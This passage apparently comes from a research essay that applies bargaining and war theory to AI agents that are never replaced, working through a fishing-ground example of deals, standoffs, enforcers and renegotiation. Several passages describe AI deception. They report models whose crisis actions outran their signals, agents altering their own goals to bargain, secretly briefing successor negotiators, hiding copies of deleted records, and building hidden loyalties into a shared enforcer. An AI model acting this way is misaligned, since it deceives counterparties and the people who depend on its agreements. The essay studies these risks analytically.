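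Suppose the fishing ground is worth 1 a year and the deals split it 60–40 one way or the other. Having no deal costs each party 0.5 a year, and a cheat earns 2 a year until the other side finds out. Under Fearon's formula, the party with the smaller share will keep the deal if the other side would detect cheating within

(1/*r*) × ln[(2 + 0.5) / (2 − 0.4)] years,

where *r* is the rate at which it discounts the future, about 9.3% a year for the ruler and 1% for the agent. The ruler keeps the deal if his rival would notice cheating within about 5 years. The agent keeps it even if detection would take 44 years, so patient agents could sustain agreements that they can barely monitor.

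But the standoff over who gets the larger share also lasts longer. If *x* and *y* are the first party's shares under the two deals, and *c*₁ and *c*₂ are the yearly losses from having no deal, then a standoff that doesn't end at once lasts on average

(*x* − *y*) / (*r*[1 + *c*₁ + *c*₂ − (*x* − *y*)]) years.

This is about 1.2 years for two such rulers and 11 years for two such agents. A party that expects to enjoy the larger share for longer values it more, and a patient party minds a year's delay less.

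The longer standoff is no worse for the agents by their own measure. In the most wasteful case the model allows, each side does as well on average as if it had taken the smaller share at the start, whatever its discount rate. People who depend on the fishing ground would find it worse, because they would wait 11 years instead of one for a settlement.

Fearon's main historical example is the arms race of the early Cold War. In 1955 the American secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, argued that the Soviet economy could not match American military output indefinitely, so the United States should not give up its advantage without getting much in return. Both governments expected to deal with each other for a long time, yet they kept up an expensive race instead of settling. Fearon grants that the difficulty of inspection was also an obstacle, and that he could not measure leaders' discount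 rates well enough to test his argument properly.

The result also depends on there being only two possible deals. In models of this kind, parties that can propose any split and know each other's position usually agree at once, however patient they are. Two agents that could divide a catch to the kilogram might never have a standoff. Delay can still occur if each is unsure what the other will accept. Fearon cites a result by Dilip Abreu and Faruk Gul in which delay occurs under almost any rules for making offers if the parties are unsure about each other's bargaining strategies. An agent would have this doubt if it suspected that a developer had built its rival never to yield.

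### When patience favours war

Patience can also lead to war between parties that know everything about each other. Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2000), in *Conflict without Misperceptions or Incomplete Information*, point out that a side that settles gives up part of today's prize and also the chance to win a permanent advantage.

An invented example shows how this works. Suppose the fishing ground now yields 100 in each period. In an armed peace, each agent takes half and spends 15 on weapons, which leaves it 35. A war ruins most of the current catch, so each agent gets only 5. But the winner takes all 100 in every later period and has nobody left to arm against. Each agent has an even chance of winning, so it expects 50 per period after the war. With a discount factor of *δ*, the two choices are worth

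peace = 35 / (1 − *δ*)

war = 5 + 50*δ* / (1 − *δ*).

War is the better choice when 5 + 45*δ* is greater than 35, which means when *δ* is above two thirds.

| Discount factor | Value of armed peace | Value of war |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 70 | 55 |
| 0.67 (two thirds) | 105 | 105 |
| 0.90 | 350 | 455 |
| 0.99 | 3,500 | 4,955 |

A patient party gives more weight to lasting effects. This protects a treaty, because cheating brings a quick gain but a lasting loss. It also endangers the peace when starting a war would bring a lasting gain after a quick loss.

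Whether replacement would restrain anyone here depends on how long a period is. If it is a year, the ruler's discount factor of 0.91 is high enough for him to go to war. If a war takes five years to bring gains, his discount factor over that time is only 0.63, so he keeps the peace, while the agent still fights because its discount factor is 0.95.

The result depends on the agents being risk-neutral, meaning that an even chance of 100 is as good to them as a certain 50. If each valued income by its square root instead, armed peace would be worth 5.9 per period and war 5, so war would never be the better choice. The result also depends on the winner taking everything and the loser not surviving. If the loser survived and the winner had to spend 35 per period guarding against it, the average income after a war would be 32.5, less than the 35 from peace.

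The other assumption is that the agents cannot disarm together. If they could disarm completely, each would get 50 per period, and neither would prefer war, however patient it was. Partial disarmament might not be enough. An agent with a discount factor of 0.99 values the war as much as a steady income of 49.55, so the two would have to cut their weapons spending from 15 each to less than 0.45 each for peace to be the better choice.

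AI agents might meet the first assumption more easily than rulers do. A ruler has only one life to risk and probably values each additional gain less than the last, whereas a developer could give an agent a goal that values every extra ton of fish equally. The second assumption fits AI agents less well. An agent with copies in many places would be hard to eliminate, and a winner unsure it had found every copy would have to stay armed.

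McBride and Skaperdas (2005), in *Explaining Conflict in Low-Income Countries*, developed a version of the argument in which the rivals face each other indefinitely and cannot enforce long-term contracts about arms. Their later laboratory experiment, reported in *Conflict, settlement, and the shadow of the future* (2014), found that open conflict became more likely as the future became more important. This result supports the prediction about how players respond to these incentives. It does not establish how often real rivals face them, and most wars between states leave both sides in existence.

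### What the agents gain

Two agents that are never replaced also avoid several dangers of succession. No successor can repudiate their promises. Neither has reason to attack a conciliatory opponent before a belligerent heir takes over, and neither can cheat in the expectation that death will soon end the punishment, as an old ruler can. Each has to learn only once how tough the other is, unless an upgrade changes what one of them can do.

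They may also be able to learn it without a crisis. In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, part of the series introduced by *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?* (Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni 2022), Clifton suggests that AGIs could copy themselves and let their rivals inspect the copies. If full disclosure would reveal a weakness, the copies could inspect each other and report only what the bargain required. A copy could credibly report the odds of winning without revealing the plan, which Japan could not do in 1904. The findings would also stay valid as long as the agent's goals stayed the same, whereas an ambassador's report on a king's character is of little use once the king is dead.

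An enforcer that both sides trust is the largest potential gain. Forethought's report on lock-in proposes that parties with different values could jointly design AI systems that represent all their interests, and give those systems enough power, including military power, to enforce a compromise. Clifton describes a similar step in which two AGIs build a successor whose goal is to carry out their treaty.

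In the fishing example, suppose such an enforcer takes 5 per period from each agent and lets both give up their weapons, so that each gets 45. A very patient agent would still attack if it had an even chance of winning. But the enforcer would side with the victim, and it would only have to cut the attacker's chance of winning to 45% for the attacker to gain nothing from war at any discount factor.

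Each side would have to be sure that the other had not built a hidden loyalty into the enforcer. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers how a country with powerful AI could reassure others that it will respect their sovereignty, and lists obstacles that apply here too. Training sometimes fails to produce the behaviour developers intend. Adversaries can design inputs that make current systems malfunction. Researchers have not solved several technical problems in proving to another country that an AI system has the properties its owner claims.

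Clifton notes that AGIs may be able to start destructive conflicts before they can build a successor of this kind, and that an AGI that spends time making itself transparent may fall behind its rivals. By Fearon's argument, a stronger guarantee could also make the first agreement harder to reach. The larger share is worth more if an enforcer would uphold the terms forever, so each side has more reason to hold out for it.

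Agents that can make binding promises can also make more believable threats. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a report from the Cooperative AI Foundation, calls credible commitment "dual-use" for this reason. Clifton warns that a modest improvement in credibility could increase the total losses from conflict, because agents might make threats more often and then have to carry them out.

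### Does turnover only cure human faults?

Much of the evidence for the benefits of turnover involves faults that an AI agent need not have, such as a leader's fear of blame or the pride that delayed the Korean armistice. An agent that cares only about its share of the catch would not refuse a settlement to stay in office or to protect its pride.

An agent with fixed goals can still change its policy. When it learns that it is losing, it can accept terms the next day that a human government might accept only after an election. If humans need successors mainly because they are bad at changing course, agents that are good at it lose little by never being replaced.

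This objection is convincing about blame and pride but weaker when a war serves the goals of the party fighting it, as the Korean War served Stalin's. An agent with the same goals and better judgment might well have continued the war too. Stalin's successors ended it because they had different needs, and a party with fixed goals cannot change in that way on its own.

The causes of conflict that Clifton lists don't depend on human weakness either. He assumes that agents always choose what they expect will best serve their goals, but they can still fight because of private information or a commitment problem. They can also make incompatible commitments, where each binds itself to a demand before it knows what the other has done.

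In Fearon's $100 dispute, war is worth $30 to each side. Suppose an agent can get $50 by proposing an even split, or it can commit irrevocably to demanding $60. If it thinks there is an 80% chance that the other side will accept $40, the demand is worth 0.8 × $60 + 0.2 × $30 = $54, so the agent makes it. If the other agent reasons the same way, both demand $60, and they go to war and get $30 each. Neither misjudged its own interests, but both were too optimistic about whether the other would accept $40.

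A human ruler can put himself in the same position by promising his backers too much, but his successor can drop the promise. If an agent that will never be replaced makes a commitment it cannot undo, the commitment stays. As a precaution, Clifton suggests that agents agree to first try to resolve any clash between their commitments by another procedure, which helps only if they agree before the clash.

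### How agents could acquire the same faults

An agent that deals with many rivals may care about its reputation much as a president cares about his job. Suppose it could end a dispute by giving up 1 a year, and would lose 3 a year by continuing. Considering only this dispute, it would do better to settle. But if ten other rivals would each demand another 0.5 a year after seeing it yield, it would lose 6 a year by settling, so it keeps fighting. Complete records make this worse because nobody forgets a concession, and an agent that is never replaced cannot attribute one to a predecessor.

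Present models already reason explicitly about commitment. In the simulated nuclear crises described in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), versions of Claude, GPT and Gemini did so in 62% to 85% of their games, depending on the model. At low levels of escalation, Claude's actions matched its signals 84% of the time, which helped build its credibility. At middle levels, its actions went further than its signals 70% of the time, which would have badly misled an opponent that had learned to trust them.

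Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) argue in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* that an AGI could have reason to change its goals to bargain more effectively if others could see at least part of what it wanted. It might make itself value keeping promises so others would trust it, or value carrying out threats so others would give way. Competition may therefore lead an agent to change its goals, which could help or harm a settlement.

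Training can make AI agents vengeful without anyone intending it. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* identifies two ways this could happen. Models may learn vengefulness from text written by vengeful people, or developers may select for it by rewarding agents for doing better than others. Suppose an agent would lose 3 points in a fight and its rival would lose 5. An agent rewarded for its own points should avoid the fight, but one rewarded for its lead over the rival would gain 2.

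Some willingness to punish is useful, since otherwise nobody would fear the consequences of cheating. According to the report, vengefulness is a crude way to deter cheating because it can inflict far more damage than deterrence requires. Clifton describes an extreme form, "unforgivingness", in which an agent would rather punish its rival forever than accept any settlement except the one it prefers. He thinks this extreme is unlikely but warns that milder forms also narrow the range of possible deals.

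Selection affects some models differently from others. In an experiment by Vallinder and Hughes, described in the Cooperative AI Foundation's report, successful strategies passed from one generation of agents to the next. Claude agents kept cooperating 80–90% of the time, while GPT-4 agents started at about 70% and declined, and Gemini agents were often below 60%. These were 2024 models, so the ranking may be outdated, but the experiment suggests that the dispositions developers give a model can matter as much as the competition it faces.

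An agent that doesn't fear blame can still behave like a culpable leader if it works for one. Suppose a manager orders an agent to win a dispute over a fishing licence and expects his board to sack him if the agent settles. He may tell it to continue long after it reports that the case is lost. The turnover that matters is then the manager's, and he can still retire, die or lose his job. He might also blame the agent and replace it, much as a wartime leader may dismiss his foreign minister.

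The objection therefore applies best to an agent that acts for itself, deals with its rival in private and learned its habits in training that didn't reward beating others. A developer could try to build such an agent, but competition would push developers toward other kinds.

### Fixed terms

Agents that have no successors could agree on another way to reopen a settlement or soften a quarrel. The simplest is an end date. An agent with stable goals should often be willing to accept one, because a temporary loss matters less. In the fishing example, an agent with a discount factor of 0.99 values the larger share at about 20 if it keeps the share forever but at only 1.9 if the deal runs for ten years, so it has much less reason to hold out over a ten-year deal. Fearon observes that governments usually agree quickly on short-term measures, such as joint action to steady a currency, while disputes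 over borders can last for decades.

The advantage shrinks if the agents expect the first deal to become a precedent, as agents with complete records might well do. They would then be bargaining over the permanent terms after all.

A known end date also gives each side a reason to break the deal before it expires. In the last period, neither has any future cooperation to lose, so both cheat. Cooperating in the period before therefore cannot secure cooperation later, so both cheat then too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier period, back to the first.

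In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, Chupilkin (2026) tested four language models, including GPT-5, and found that war was more common when the players knew how many rounds there would be. In each round, two copies of a model chose between attacking and doing nothing, and any attack ended the game. A player did best by attacking a peaceful opponent. War ended 65% of games when the players didn't know the number of rounds, and every game when they knew there would be ten. Letting the players exchange messages in games of unknown length reduced the share from 65% to 42.5%.

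The game is harsher than most treaties, since the victim of an attack can never retaliate. But it suggests that the relationship should continue after an agreement's term ends. Agents that expect to sign another agreement still have something to lose by cheating near the end of the current one.

If the agents take turns holding the fishing ground, the holder must also hand it over when its term ends. With five-year terms and the payoffs of the Osnabrück model, a holder that leaves on time gives up only about 1.3 years' worth of the prize compared with an even chance of keeping it forever. The prospect of fairly small losses from a war would therefore be enough to make it leave. It would give up more if possession gave it better than even odds of winning, so the agents would need to stop the holder from fortifying the ground during its term.

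### Scheduled renegotiation

The agents could instead keep the agreement permanently in force but adjust the shares at set intervals. Each adjustment would bring the terms back into line with the balance of power, as a new reign did when an earlier promise lapsed.

The rounds would have to be frequent. In the $100 dispute, where a war costs each side $20, both sides accept an even split until one side's chance of winning rises above 70%. Two agents that started with equal strength should therefore meet again before either one's chance has risen by 20 percentage points. If their strength depended on fast-growing computing power, they might have to meet every few months.

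A growing agent would accept this arrangement, but a declining one might not. It can foresee its share shrinking over many rounds, and a patient agent takes all of them into account. If a decisive war would fix its share for good, it may prefer to fight while the odds are still even. It would probably need a guaranteed minimum share to accept.

The growing agent would keep to that minimum only while it stood to lose more than it gained by breaking it. Once it was strong enough, it would take the rest to serve its own goals, even if it had signed in good faith. A guaranteed minimum therefore requires something like the joint enforcer. Without one, scheduled renegotiation can manage small changes in strength but not a rival's steady rise to dominance.

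### Replacing the negotiators

An agent could also replace the copy that negotiates for it while keeping its goals. Two rivals could agree to use the resets that Forethought's report proposes to counter goal drift, so that neither negotiator had spent years in the dispute.

An agent with stable goals would have little reason to refuse a new negotiator that shared those goals. By Omohundro's argument, it would resist one with more conciliatory goals. The replacement could therefore drop a habit of retaliating or an obsession with an old defeat, but it would want the same share of the catch.

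Replacing negotiators regularly could also discourage the two sides from committing to incompatible demands. A negotiator gains nothing by vowing never to accept less than $60 if everyone knows that the vow won't bind the successor who arrives next month. Each side would like to keep this tactic while denying it to its rival, so it should agree to replacement only if both sides replace their negotiators at the same time.

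But an agent might break the agreement by secretly briefing the new negotiator on everything the old one had learned, including the vow. Its rival might find out by inspecting a copy of the new negotiator, but only if the agent provided a true copy. Replacement also brings back some of the testing that new leaders face, unless the rival can confirm by inspection that the newcomer is as tough as its predecessor.

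### Deleting the record

The agents could agree to destroy their records of old injuries. This looks like a loss at first to an agent with stable goals, because the records help it predict what its rival will do. Deletion could also remove proof of good faith, and in Acemoglu and Wolitzky's later model, a shared record lets two peaceful sides recover from a misunderstanding.

Sometimes, though, a party does better if it cannot use what it knows. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) gives examples of games in which a defender is worse off with a well-informed AI's help than without it. In one, the AI always gains by telling the defender what it has learned, and the attacker knows this and acts accordingly. The defender would do better if the AI could commit in advance to saying nothing useful, but that promise isn't credible once the AI has the information.

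A record of old injuries could create the same difficulty. Suppose each fishing agent would disarm if it were sure the other would never demand compensation for past raids. Each promises not to, but both know that either could gain by breaking its promise once the other had disarmed. If the demand can succeed only with proof of the raids, deleting the proof makes the promise believable. An agent with stable goals could accept this trade if it valued disarmament more than its own claims.

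Keeping to the agreement is harder, because an agent can easily copy its records and hide the copy. A side that secretly keeps a copy can still make its demand later, so each side has a reason to cheat and to expect the other to cheat. Inspectors can confirm that a particular file is gone, but they can't rule out a copy elsewhere.

Two agents could instead keep their records and agree not to use them to demand compensation, an approach suggested by the Athenian amnesty of 403 BC. Neither would need to search the other's archives to check compliance, because it would notice any forbidden demand it received.
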